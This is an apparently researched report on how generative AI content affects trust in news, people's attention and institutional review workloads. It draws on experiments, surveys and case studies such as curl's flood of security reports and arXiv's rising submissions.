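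The newspaper could link about 6,000 of these people to its records. In the three days after the quiz, the AI group visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5 percent more often than the control group, or roughly one extra visit per person every nine days. The effect shrank over the next three weeks. It came from people who already read the paper heavily, and light readers didn't change their habits.

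The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 4.1 percent of the control group had cancelled, compared with 2.9 percent of the AI group, which the researchers describe as a drop of about a third. With about 3,000 people in each group, the difference is fewer than 40 subscribers. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, so the quiz probably did reduce cancellations, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Stated willingness to pay for news didn't change. Based on a survey alone, the quiz would have seemed to slightly damage the newspaper.

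This experiment tested the effect of learning that fakes are hard to spot, not the effect of seeing large numbers of them. Readers saw three pairs of pictures, learned that they couldn't tell real from fake, and then went back to their usual news. Most of them also paid for the newspaper and gave it nearly the maximum trust score, so they had an obvious source to turn to. People who get their news from TikTok and have never subscribed to anything might instead give up on news altogether. The quiz may also have worked partly as an advertisement for the newspaper, by reminding readers that its journalists know about fakes.

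In February 2026, the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no detectable effect on concern or on trust in any source. The estimate for concern was −0.02 SD, precise enough to rule out another effect of 0.3 SD. But the survey was a poor test of trust in the newspaper, because the average score was 2.997 out of 3. Since the sample was different, the survey also can't show when the original readers' worry wore off.

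The team has since run a larger trial with the same newspaper. Its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), describes about 150,000 subscribers in three groups. One group received an article on how to spot deepfake videos, another received an ordinary article, and the third received no email. The planned outcomes are browsing and subscriptions. The trial doesn't include a survey of trust, so it won't show whether attitudes and behaviour diverge again.

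### Why demand can rise as trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain their result with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, but every outlet's reports contain some error, and the more widely an outlet's reports vary around the truth, the less readers want them. Generative AI increases this variance by Δ for ordinary outlets. A trustworthy outlet can keep out some of the new errors, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

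Suppose a reader weights each of her sources by 1 ÷ the variance of its errors, which is the best way to combine independent reports. Her newspaper has a variance of 1 and her social media feed a variance of 4, so the newspaper gets 80 percent of the weight. If AI fakes add 3 to both variances, the newspaper's share falls to 64 percent. But if the newspaper keeps out nine-tenths of the new errors (α = 0.1), its variance rises only to 1.3 and its share rises to 84 percent. She then relies on the newspaper more than before, even though she trusts it a little less, because the feed has worsened much more.

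With these numbers, the newspaper gains only if it keeps out more than three-quarters of the new errors. Readers would still come to rely less on an outlet that checks its material better than the feed does but falls short of that threshold. In an extended version of the model, outlets can pay to become more trustworthy, and more misinformation generally leads them to invest more.

The model assumes that readers know which outlets are good at keeping errors out. This is probably true of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s subscribers, but it's less likely to hold for people who find an unfamiliar site through a search, especially when operations like DC Weekly use AI to fill a fake newspaper with convincing articles.

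### The liar's dividend

Distrust of genuine evidence helps people who have something to hide. Legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments to measure it, five studies with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022.

Participants read or watched a real story about one of four politicians, two from each party, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the studies, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. The researchers wrote two versions of this claim, one stressing how hard it is to know what's true these days ("uncertainty") and the other blaming political opponents ("rallying"). Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. Two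 of the studies used both text and video.

| Type of claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | +0.19 SD | +0.24 SD | Not significant | Not significant |
| Rallying | +0.15 SD | +0.21 SD | Not significant | +0.14 SD |

The lie worked against written reports. In the 2021 study, the share of people who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent, and the lie worked on supporters of the other party too. It mostly failed against video, though by the second study people had become more familiar with deepfakes and the 2022 elections had just taken place. The wording also differed, since politicians denied the written story but called the video a deepfake. That claim may be harder to believe because it implies that somebody went to the trouble of making a fake video.

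Support rose more consistently than belief in the scandal fell. In the last study, 44 percent of people believed the story when the politician stayed silent, compared with 35 or 36 percent when the politician falsely called it misinformation. Earlier studies, which used a vaguer question, found no significant change in belief. General trust in the media didn't fall after a false claim compared with silence. It was 0.12 SD lower than after an apology, but Schiff and colleagues suggest the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

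It is hard to attribute any of this to AI, because support was only 0.06 SD lower when a politician denied the story without mentioning misinformation than when the politician claimed it was misinformation, and the difference wasn't significant. Politicians may have gained as much from false denials fifty years ago. But ordinary denials may also work better now that people expect fakes. Testing this would require varying how many fakes people had seen before they heard the denial, which these experiments didn't do.

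*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability that researchers can calculate. For a recording with no digital signature to prove its origin, the dividend is the probability a sensible viewer would give to its being fake. In the earlier example of 100 genuine bribery videos, a guilty mayor's dividend is 8 percent with 9 fakes in circulation and 47 percent with 90.

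If 80 of the 100 genuine videos carry a signature that forgers can't copy, the dividend on those 80 falls to zero. Only 20 of the 110 unsigned videos are genuine, so the dividend on each unsigned video rises to 82 percent. Signing therefore helps a broadcaster whose cameras can sign video, but it leaves a witness with an old phone worse off than before anyone started signing.

Outside experiments, people do dismiss genuine videos. Early in Sudan's current war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that any footage of him was fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites a survey of 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour, in which 47.4 percent distrusted the video or weren't sure about it. Some probably wanted the rumour to be true, since a third of the people surveyed said the news had made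 them happy. The survey doesn't show what people would have thought in a world without deepfakes, but it suggests that the reassuring results for video may not apply in a war, when people have strong loyalties and no easy way to check.

A denial can be useful even when nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who responds to a video of himself giving an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned his voice. The claim may help him in court even if it never persuades the judges, and a survey of belief would miss that benefit. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) comes closer to measuring it with a question about how easily someone could convince others that a real photo or video was AI-generated.

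### Side effects of warnings and labels

The readers in the German experiment lost some trust after a quiz about fakes, though no fake in the news had deceived them. Other attempts to protect people can also lower trust. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested a typical warning on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how people can use AI to make political disinformation, another watched a video about AI art, and a control group watched nothing. All three groups then judged whether the events in eight news items, four real and four AI-generated, had happened.

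The warning raised the odds that people called an item fake by 16 percent, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 54 percent. The increase was similar for real and fake news. Many people who saw the warning wrote that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe. But the evidence for the effect is fairly weak. The groups did not differ significantly in d′ or c, which the researchers calculated from only eight answers per person. The test that did find a difference treated those eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

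Tulin and colleagues cite a larger experiment from 2024, in which 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw fact-checks, media literacy tips or news reports about misinformation, or were in a control group. In the United States and Poland, most of these measures reduced belief in false claims, and most also reduced belief in true ones. In Hong Kong, the effects were too small to detect. People's reported general trust in institutions hardly changed anywhere, even where they came to doubt particular claims.

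Some of the fact-checks still helped people tell true from false. One kind lowered Americans' belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true ones by only 0.11. But if those drops applied across a news diet that is 5 percent false, the total loss of belief in true items would be nearly six times the loss in false ones. All the effects in the American sample had disappeared a week later. Inoculation training didn't make people more sceptical overall.

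Labels can also lower belief in accurate content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines* reports that this effect was a third the size of that of a "False" label. Readers seem to have assumed that an AI had written the whole article without supervision.

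Yet a label that lowers perceived accuracy doesn't necessarily make a message less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labelling them as AI-written didn't change how persuasive they were, even though most people believed the label. Readers can judge an argument about paying student athletes for themselves, but they have to rely on whoever wrote a headline about a distant event.

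At least some distrust comes from talk about fakes, so distrust could grow even if the number of fakes stayed the same. Researchers could separate the effect of fakes from the effect of warnings by randomly assigning people to see many fakes or none and, within each group, to see a warning about fakes or not. If they test only people who have seen both, they may attribute distrust to the fakes when the warning caused it.

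### What trust surveys can show

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of about 2,000 people in each country or territory, 37 percent said they trusted most news most of the time. That is down from 40 percent in each of the previous three years and is the lowest figure since the series began in 2015. In the United States, it is 25 percent. The share concerned about telling real from fake news online rose 4 points to 62 percent.

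Many things besides the spread of AI content changed over the same period and could help explain these figures. Trust in governments and politicians has also fallen, and politicians in several countries have attacked journalists directly. In the five countries where trust in news fell most, it fell much further than trust in any single news brand. People there seem to have become more worried about news as a whole than about the outlets they know.

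Trust may have declined partly because more people now get their news on social media, and only 22 percent of people trust news there. Suppose people trust traditional outlets 52 percent of the time and social media 22 percent of the time. If traditional outlets supply 60 percent of their news, average trust is 40 percent. If that share drops to 50 percent, average trust falls to 37 percent, even though people trust each source as much as before. The real shift was probably smaller. The share of people using social media for news rose by 3 points in the past year, and a 3-point shift in people's news from traditional outlets to social media would lower average trust by about 1 point.

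A yearly survey can show when and where people's answers changed. To link the change to AI, researchers would also need to know how much AI content different people saw, and those amounts would have to differ for some reason other than people's own choices. Rising concern is especially weak evidence of rising exposure, since just three pairs of pictures raised concern by 0.3 SD in Germany.

### Damage or sensible adjustment?

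Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, thinks widespread distrust may be both reasonable and harmful. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) argues that as convincing fakes become common and cheap to make, societies may rationally start to discount all digital evidence. He worries that people will either believe the fakes or believe nothing, and that both outcomes help those who want to avoid being held to account.

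Ferrara calls the resulting burden of verification an "epistemic tax". A firm that once accepted a photographed receipt now has to check it against other records, and a newsroom has to authenticate a video before showing it. He says this burden is heaviest for people without lawyers, specialised tools or verified accounts. He predicts that people will rely more on authenticated channels, that corrections will take longer, that institutions will spend more on verification, and that more people will dismiss real evidence as fake. The extra visits to *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fit the first prediction, though they came from readers who already trusted it.

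Much of this adjustment is arguably healthy. Doubting a video is reasonable when fakes like it are common, as in the bribery example. Tulin and colleagues note that scepticism can also lead people to check facts if they doubt because they want to be accurate. The German readers' doubts didn't drive them away from good journalism.

The case against doubt is that it often spreads to evidence that doesn't deserve it, which is harmful when most news is accurate. The Canadians who watched a warning about AI doubted real news as well as fakes. Even well-founded doubt about video hurts honest witnesses, who didn't cause it and can't remove it.

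Both sides can be right about different kinds of evidence. It makes sense to trust anonymous videos less when forgers make more of them, but much less sense to trust a newspaper less when its error rate hasn't changed. A measure of average trust mixes both kinds of distrust.

### The trust gap

A better measure would compare how much people trust reliable sources with how much they trust unreliable ones:

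*trust gap = average trust in reliable sources − average trust in unreliable sources*

The Reuters Institute uses "trust gap" to mean the difference between trust in news overall and trust in news on platforms such as Facebook. This gap doesn't measure whether people trust the right sources, because reliable outlets publish on those platforms too.

The next table shows why the gap is more informative than the average. In each of the three groups exposed to AI content, average trust has fallen from 55 to 45 on a 100-point scale.

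| Readers | Trust in reliable sources | Trust in unreliable sources | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 40 | 55 | 30 |
| More selective | 68 | 22 | 45 | 46 |
| More suspicious of everything | 60 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Less able to tell sources apart | 50 | 40 | 45 | 10 |

Selective readers are better off, since they have mostly stopped trusting sources that didn't deserve it. Readers in the last row have been harmed the most. The gap doesn't change for readers who became suspicious of everything, so researchers should always report trust in reliable sources next to it. These two measures of trust in sources are roughly analogous to d′ and c, which are used for individual stories.

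Researchers have to establish which sources are reliable before seeing the results. Professional fact-checkers could rate a sample of each outlet's stories without knowing which outlet published them. The list should include reliable and unreliable sources that appeal to each political side. Otherwise, the gap in trust between the two groups will partly measure partisanship. Researchers should also repeat the ratings, because people are right to trust a newspaper less if it starts publishing unchecked AI articles.

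The German data allow a rough test of the measure. If *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the public broadcasters count as reliable and the other four sources as less reliable, the gap in trust between the two sets was 2.33 points on the three-point scale in the control group. After the AI quiz, trust fell by 0.021 points for the reliable sources and 0.037 for the less reliable ones, so the gap widened by 0.016. But among the readers whose browsing the newspaper could track, the gap narrowed by 0.007. The safest interpretation is that the quiz made people very slightly more suspicious of all the sources. Trust in the newspaper was also already close to 3 and trust in X close to zero, so the scale left little room for the first to rise or the second to fall.

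Researchers can calculate a similar gap for behaviour by comparing the time people spend on reliable and unreliable sources. They can't calculate it from *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s records, which cover only its own pages. The extra visits may have replaced time spent on TikTok or time spent watching the evening news on an equally reliable public broadcaster.

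## Measuring exhausted attention in individuals

In tests of confusion and distrust, people look at something and judge it. But a flood of content can also change what people look at, or whether they look at all. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He went on to say that people then have to divide their attention among more sources than they have time for (reproduced in Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations*).

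A shortage of attention can have three effects. *Displacement* means that people see one item instead of another. *Overload* means that they look at each item less carefully. *Withdrawal* means that they stop looking.

Suppose a woman spends 20 minutes every evening on a feed of 40 items, half of them reliable news, and gives each item 30 seconds. Her feed then gains 40 items of harmless filler, such as dance clips.

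| Her response | Items seen | Reliable items seen | Seconds on each | Minutes on reliable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filler | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Displacement | 40 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Overload | 80 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Withdrawal (she leaves after 4 minutes) | 8 | 2 | 30 | 1 |

A record of her total time on reliable news would show the same loss from displacement as from overload. But with displacement she never hears about half the stories, while with overload she glances at all of them and may not have time to check any.

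### Posts that change the subject

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) found that Chinese officials have flooded social media with posts that avoid the controversies of the day and rarely argue with the government's critics. Journalists and academics had believed that the government was paying people to argue with its critics online, and called them the "50c party" after their rumoured fee per post.

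In December 2014, an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. Workers had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them, so researchers could identify 43,757 posts as fabricated. Nearly all came from government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus. In a random sample of 200, the researchers found none that argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. They estimated that about 80 percent of the leaked posts were "cheerleading", such as praise for revolutionary martyrs.

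To look beyond Zhanggong, the researchers needed a way to recognise such accounts without a leak. They chose accounts that had ten followers or fewer and had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts. In a sample of 100 counties, 64 percent of the posts from these accounts were cheerleading and 4 percent were argumentative. The researchers then posed as ordinary users and asked account holders whether they had experience of guiding public opinion online. Of the suspected propagandists, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of known propagandists and 19 percent of other users.

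King and colleagues estimated that the Chinese government fabricated 448 million posts a year. The leaked emails contained 30,215 posts from one year but covered only 202 of the 1,031 suspect accounts in Zhanggong district, so they multiplied by 1,031 ÷ 202 to get about 154,000 posts, or 0.53 per internet user in the district. They scaled this up to the province and then to China, but used two different counts of the province's internet users, about 20 million and 14.7 million. Using a single count would give a total of about 328 million. Both totals assume that the district is roughly typical of the country.

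About half the posts went to government websites. The other 212 million were among roughly 80 billion posts a year on commercial sites, or about 1 in 380. (King and colleagues give 1 in 178, but that ratio counts all 448 million posts, including those on government sites.) So few posts would displace very little if spread evenly, but they came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan in 2013, for example, the district published 1,100 posts on subjects such as local economic development.

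These posts would score near zero on a persuasion test. A reader who learns that the martyrs were heroic has no reason to change her mind about a riot that the post doesn't mention, and she probably admired the martyrs already. The test also wouldn't detect any displacement of other reading, because the researcher decides what both groups read.

To measure displacement, researchers have to let people choose what to read and record what they miss. King and colleagues couldn't do this, and they say they don't know how distracting the posts were. They also only inferred that the government meant to distract people. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, came around Qingming, a festival that has often been a focus for protest. But people honour the dead at Qingming, so officials may have written about martyrs simply because it was the obvious topic.

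In her later book *Censored*, Roberts distinguishes two ways to make information harder to reach without banning it. Friction makes a particular item harder to get to, for instance by slowing down a website. Flooding leaves the item where it is and surrounds it with other material. Researchers can measure both by how much time they add for the reader. If a report on a riot was third in a feed and is now sixtieth, someone who gives each item two seconds must scroll for about two minutes to reach it. A censor could impose the same delay by making the page slow to load. But readers will notice a slow page and may resent it, while they are unlikely to realize they missed a report further down the feed.

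### How much one person can take in

*Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf, 2014) looked for a limit on attention in Twitter's records from July to September 2009. Twitter showed posts newest first at the time, so the researchers could reconstruct what was in a person's feed when that person retweeted a post. Their data covered 5.7 million active users and 318 million tweets.

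Among people who received up to about 30 tweets an hour, the chance of passing on any one tweet was roughly constant. Above that rate, it fell steadily:

*chance of passing on a tweet ∝ (tweets received per hour)^−0.65*

The exponent would be 0 if people kept up however many tweets arrived, and −1 if they passed on a fixed number, so that every addition displaced something else. The actual figure is closer to −1 than to 0. Someone who receives ten times as many tweets is only 22 percent as likely to pass on each one, and passes on about 2.2 times as many in total. If the whole increase were filler, and filler had the same effect as other tweets, each reliable post would be nearly four-fifths less likely to be passed on.

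Overloaded users also relied on relatively few sources. Among people who followed more than about 100 accounts, those who followed twice as many passed on posts from only about a fifth more sources. People with busy feeds were far less likely to adopt a *hashtag*, a label that people add to posts on a topic, and their highest adoption rate was a tenth of the highest rate among people with quiet feeds.

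Only 10 percent of active users were above the limit, but they did 45 percent of the retweeting. Overload among a few well-connected people could therefore keep information from many others who have time to read it. Researchers who simulate social networks often limit each user's attention for this reason.

The study doesn't establish that a busier feed caused any of this, because people chose how many accounts to follow. Someone may follow 2,000 accounts out of politeness, without intending to read them all. Retweets also can't separate displacement from overload, since a person who didn't retweet a post may have skimmed it or never seen it. Displacement probably played a large part, since people were over ten times less likely to retweet a post from beyond the first 100 places in their feed than one from the first ten.

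An experiment could isolate overload by making sure everyone sees all the items being compared. Researchers could give people ten minutes to judge either 20 headlines or 60, with the same 20 in both sets, and compare the groups only on those 20. They would record the seconds spent on each headline, how often people opened a link to check it, and d′. If the group with 60 headlines did worse, displacement couldn't be the reason.

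### Tired of the subject

People can also tire of a subject without reading much about it. In the repeated-message experiment described earlier, So and Song's *Two faces of message repetition*, the researchers used five messages to compare the theory that repetition makes a message easier to process and therefore more appealing with the theory that it wears people out. Each theory fit a different group of readers. Those who were hostile to scientific authority grew tired of messages about climate change and became less supportive of climate action.

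A campaign that repeats accurate information can therefore lose some of the people it most wants to reach. Harvard Chan School's *Does message repetition aid persuasion?* advises campaigners to try a different strategy with these people instead of repeating the message.

Some reactions don't wear off with repetition. *Fanning the flames or burning out* reports an experiment in which people read a different threatening news story about climate change on each of three days. The stories frightened them as much at the end as at the start. But three days is a short time, and a person can be both frightened by a subject and sick of it. Repetition can also help propagandists even as readers tire. The University of Melbourne's *Repeating aids believing* reports that a single repetition made even climate-sceptic claims seem truer to people who accept climate science.

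### Turning away from the news

The most widely quoted evidence of withdrawal comes from the Reuters Institute's yearly survey. In 2026, 42 percent of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. In *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 1* (2026), the institute's podcast about the survey, lead author Jim Egan says this is basically unchanged from the previous year. He adds that the share of people interested in news has dropped by about 15 percentage points in five years, to less than half. "Casual users", who have little interest in news and rarely follow it, have grown from 16 percent of the audience to about a quarter.

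Volume is one reason people give for avoiding news, but not the main one. *Ten talking points from the Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025* lists the effect on mood first, at 39 percent, and feeling overwhelmed second, at 31 percent. These are probably percentages of the people who avoid news, who made up 40 percent of the sample that year. If so, about 12 percent of all respondents avoid news partly because it overwhelms them. Nic Newman, who led the report until 2025, said in Ara's *The information disconnection is triggered* that the reasons differ between countries, but that people everywhere feel the news is relentlessly negative. A large volume of alarming stories might strengthen that feeling, but cheerful filler wouldn't.

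Newman also describes people who ration bad news, which isn't necessarily harmful. Someone who replaces three hours of scrolling with one evening bulletin sees much less content but may be better informed. Withdrawal counts as harm only if it reduces what people learn from reliable sources, and researchers can't determine that by asking people whether they avoid "the news".

### What people say and what they do

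Self-reports and records of behaviour can give very different estimates of fatigue. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues cite surveys in which two-thirds of Twitter users felt they received too many posts, but by their own measure only a tenth of active users were overloaded. The figures cover different people and years, but the gap is still large enough to matter. Many people seem to find a feed excessive well before it changes what they pass on. The German newspaper readers who became more worried about misinformation even visited the paper's site more often.

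News avoidance is also partly an attitude, as Mitali Mukherjee, the Reuters Institute's director, says in the podcast. A man who skips stories about a war but reads everything else may call himself an avoider, while one who has drifted from newspapers to football clips over five years may not, because he never decided to stop following the news.

Records of behaviour can also mislead when they cover only one outlet's site or app. In 30 of the 48 countries and territories surveyed in 2026, more people got news from social media and video networks than from news organisations' own sites and apps. A newspaper that sees fewer visits from a reader might conclude that she has given up on news when she now watches its reporters on TikTok. The best evidence would combine a regular survey with a record of everything the same people open on their phones, to show whether reported fatigue comes before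 a drop in reading.

When the Reuters Institute asked people in 2025 where they would first go to check a doubtful story, 38 percent chose news outlets they trust, 35 percent official sources and 25 percent fact-checkers. These answers describe what people think they would do with one story, but don't measure how many doubtful stories they actually check on an evening with 80 items in the feed.

### A mock-feed experiment

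Researchers could measure all three effects with an artificial social media feed. Everyone would get the same 20 reliable news items. One group would get nothing else, and the others would also get 20 or 80 filler items, mixed in at random. The filler should be true and unrelated to the news, so that any harm comes from its volume and not from persuasion. Some of the news items should leave out an important detail that readers can find through a link, to give them a reason to check.

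Participants should be free to stop at any point without losing pay, because otherwise withdrawal would be almost impossible to observe. The experiment should also run for several weeks, since someone may put up with one tedious session but not open the app again.

The main outcomes are how many of the 20 reliable items each person opens, remembers and checks. To measure memory, researchers could show people the 20 headlines the next day, mixed with 20 invented ones, and calculate d′ so that people who claim to recognise everything don't score well. To measure checking, they should count clicks on the link, searches, comments read and questions to a chatbot, because younger people are more likely than older ones to say they check stories through comments and chatbots.

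It also helps to record how many items appear on the screen. The next table gives invented results for an average participant.

| Reliable items, out of 20 | No filler | 80 items of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared on the screen | 18 | 9 |
| Opened | 9 | 3 |
| Remembered the next day | 6 | 1 |

Filler cut the number of reliable items a person remembered from six to one. People saw 9 reliable items instead of 18, opened a third of them instead of half, and remembered a third of those they opened instead of two-thirds. With filler, only one item in five was reliable, so someone who saw nine reliable items scrolled past about 45 items in total, compared with 18 without filler. The fall from 18 to 9 is therefore displacement. If people had stopped after ten items and seen only two reliable ones, the cause would have been withdrawal.

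The later steps are harder to interpret. People with crowded feeds may open only the stories that interest them most, and they will probably read and remember those well. Comparing only the opened items could therefore make filler look helpful, so researchers should base the main result on all 20 reliable items, including those a person never opened. To test for overload separately, they could place a few of those items at the top of every feed, where everybody would see them.

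### Whether ranking keeps the flood out

The feeds in the Twitter study were unranked. Platforms now rank posts and remove much of the spam, so most AI content may never reach anyone. On the marketplace for 3D models, AI-generated items made up a far smaller share of earnings than of stock. If a platform ranked its feed perfectly by quality, the 20 reliable items would stay at the top however much filler was added.

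This is a good reason not to infer exhausted attention from the amount of AI content online. But a filter that removes a fixed share of filler lets more through as the total grows. Suppose 100 items of filler would reach a reader each day and the platform removes 95 percent of them, leaving five. If AI increases the supply to 2,000 items, the same filter lets through 100, as many as the reader would have seen earlier with no filter. To keep the number at five, the platform would have to remove 99.75 percent, and a stricter filter will usually remove a larger number of reliable items by mistake.

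Ranking also helps only if it favours the right things. A platform that promotes whatever people watch longest could put well-made filler above a report on the local water supply. People can protect themselves by sticking to a few familiar sources, as the overloaded Twitter users did, but then reliable new sources will struggle to reach them. Ranking can't help people whose job is to read everything that arrives, such as court staff and journal reviewers.

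AI can also save attention. Richard Fletcher, the Reuters Institute's director of research, says in the podcast that some people use chatbots to summarise the news or make it easier to understand. So far, those who do this tend to follow the news closely already, so people who follow it casually, and are most likely to give up on it, probably get the least help.

The mock feed could test how well ranking protects people's learning from filler. Researchers would randomly assign people to see the same mixture of news and filler in random order, in the order a real platform's ranking would produce, or with the most reliable items first. If 80 items of filler reduce what people learn in the random feed but not in the platform-ranked feed, the platform's ranking is protecting them, at least from that kind and amount of filler.

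## Measuring overload in institutions

Judges, journal editors and volunteers who fix security flaws can't ignore the day's submissions the way a person can ignore a crowded feed, because one of them may matter a great deal. Courts must rule on the motions they receive, and American regulators must respond to significant public comments on proposed rules. Newsrooms read tips, and software projects read security reports, because missing a real one could cause harm.

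These institutions could be this open because submitting something used to take effort. In 2019, curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations, began paying for reports of security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine reports, or roughly $1,100 each. If writing a report takes a day in which the writer could have earned $300, the report needs at least a 27 percent chance of being genuine to be worth writing. If AI cuts that cost to $1, a 1 in 1,100 chance is enough.

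*AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), lists 50 kinds of submission that used to depend on this sort of effort, including letters to elected officials, patent applications, insurance claims, scholarship essays and dating messages. He rates each piece of evidence from one to three stars and flags claims that are unverified, contested or from an interested party.

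The entry on cold emails shows how much the quality of the evidence varies. The finding that AI wrote 51 percent of spam by April 2025 rests on academic research and gets three stars. A blog post predicting the "practical extinction" of cold email by 2027 gets one star, with a warning that none of its figures trace back to a primary source. Even the three-star finding doesn't show that anyone received more spam, since spammers may only have changed how they write it. Narayanan collected examples of a pattern, so his list can't show how often institutions cope.

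### Why a small increase can cause a long delay

A reviewer who can handle ten submissions a day and receives eight has time to spare on average. Submissions still wait, because some days bring twelve and some cases take all morning. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, submissions arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and one reviewer handles them in order at an average rate of μ a day. The average time from arrival to decision is then:

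*average time = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)*

Multiplying that time by the arrival rate gives the average number of submissions in the reviewer's hands. With a capacity of ten a day:

| Arrivals per day | Average days to a decision | Average number pending |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 99 |

A 19 percent rise in arrivals, from 8 to 9.5 a day, quadruples the delay. This happens even if all the extra submissions are junk and the reviewer correctly rejects every one, because genuine submissions have to wait behind them. A study that measured only wrong decisions would find no harm. At ten or more arrivals a day, the backlog keeps growing for as long as arrivals stay that high.

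The damage depends on the total reviewing work, which includes the time spent recognising bad submissions. Fifteen submissions that a reviewer can dismiss in a tenth of the usual time add only as much work as 1.5 ordinary ones. AI increases the work when it makes bad submissions look good, because reviewers take longer to recognise them.

Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that submissions to one journal have risen 42 percent since ChatGPT's launch. The same rise would take the reviewer in the example from 8 submissions a day to more than 11, which is more than she can handle. A real journal, however, has had over three years to recruit more reviewers. It could also get reviewers to read faster, which would keep delays short but let more mistakes through, so researchers need to track errors as well as waiting times.

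### Security reports to curl

In the first half of 2025, curl received about two security reports a week. About 20 percent were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and only about 5 percent described genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the seven-person security team looked at each report, usually for about half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours. Some members had only three hours a week for curl. In total, each report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work, which comes to 30 to 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability.

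Stenberg tried several ways to keep bad reports out, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI on a form, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and Google has since paused its own open-source scheme, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

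By April the slop had almost disappeared, but the workload had grown. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 percent were confirmed as vulnerabilities, slightly above the share before AI. Since the confirmed share was also three times that of 2025, there were about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Plausible reports also take longer to assess than obvious nonsense.

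Ending the payments may have prevented some of the slop, but it probably isn't the main explanation. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Better AI tools would explain why it happened in so many projects at once.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | What curl did |
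|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Kept paying, but considered stopping |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | Had stopped paying |
| July 2026 | Closed to reports | None | Took a month off |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | 13 awaiting publication | Moved minor reports into public view |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 in one email | 5 (11%) | Applied a stricter definition |

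The October figures come from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 24, 2026, which also announced that contributors could have no more than two proposed code changes open at once. The larger change was asking people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Over 90 percent of reports in recent years were below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that public filing gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, but he sees no way to avoid it while every key maintainer is overloaded.

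The November reports came from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, which curl had asked to join. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 36 of the 45 supposed vulnerabilities were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. Another had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The valid share is 11 percent if only vulnerabilities count and 91 percent if any real problem does. curl had just raised its bar for what counts as a minor vulnerability, so comparing the 11 percent with spring's 15 or 16 percent would exaggerate the fall in quality.

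### Papers submitted to arXiv

arXiv is a website where scientists post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each one meets basic standards of scholarship, but don't review it in full. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled again in two, to 40,363. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

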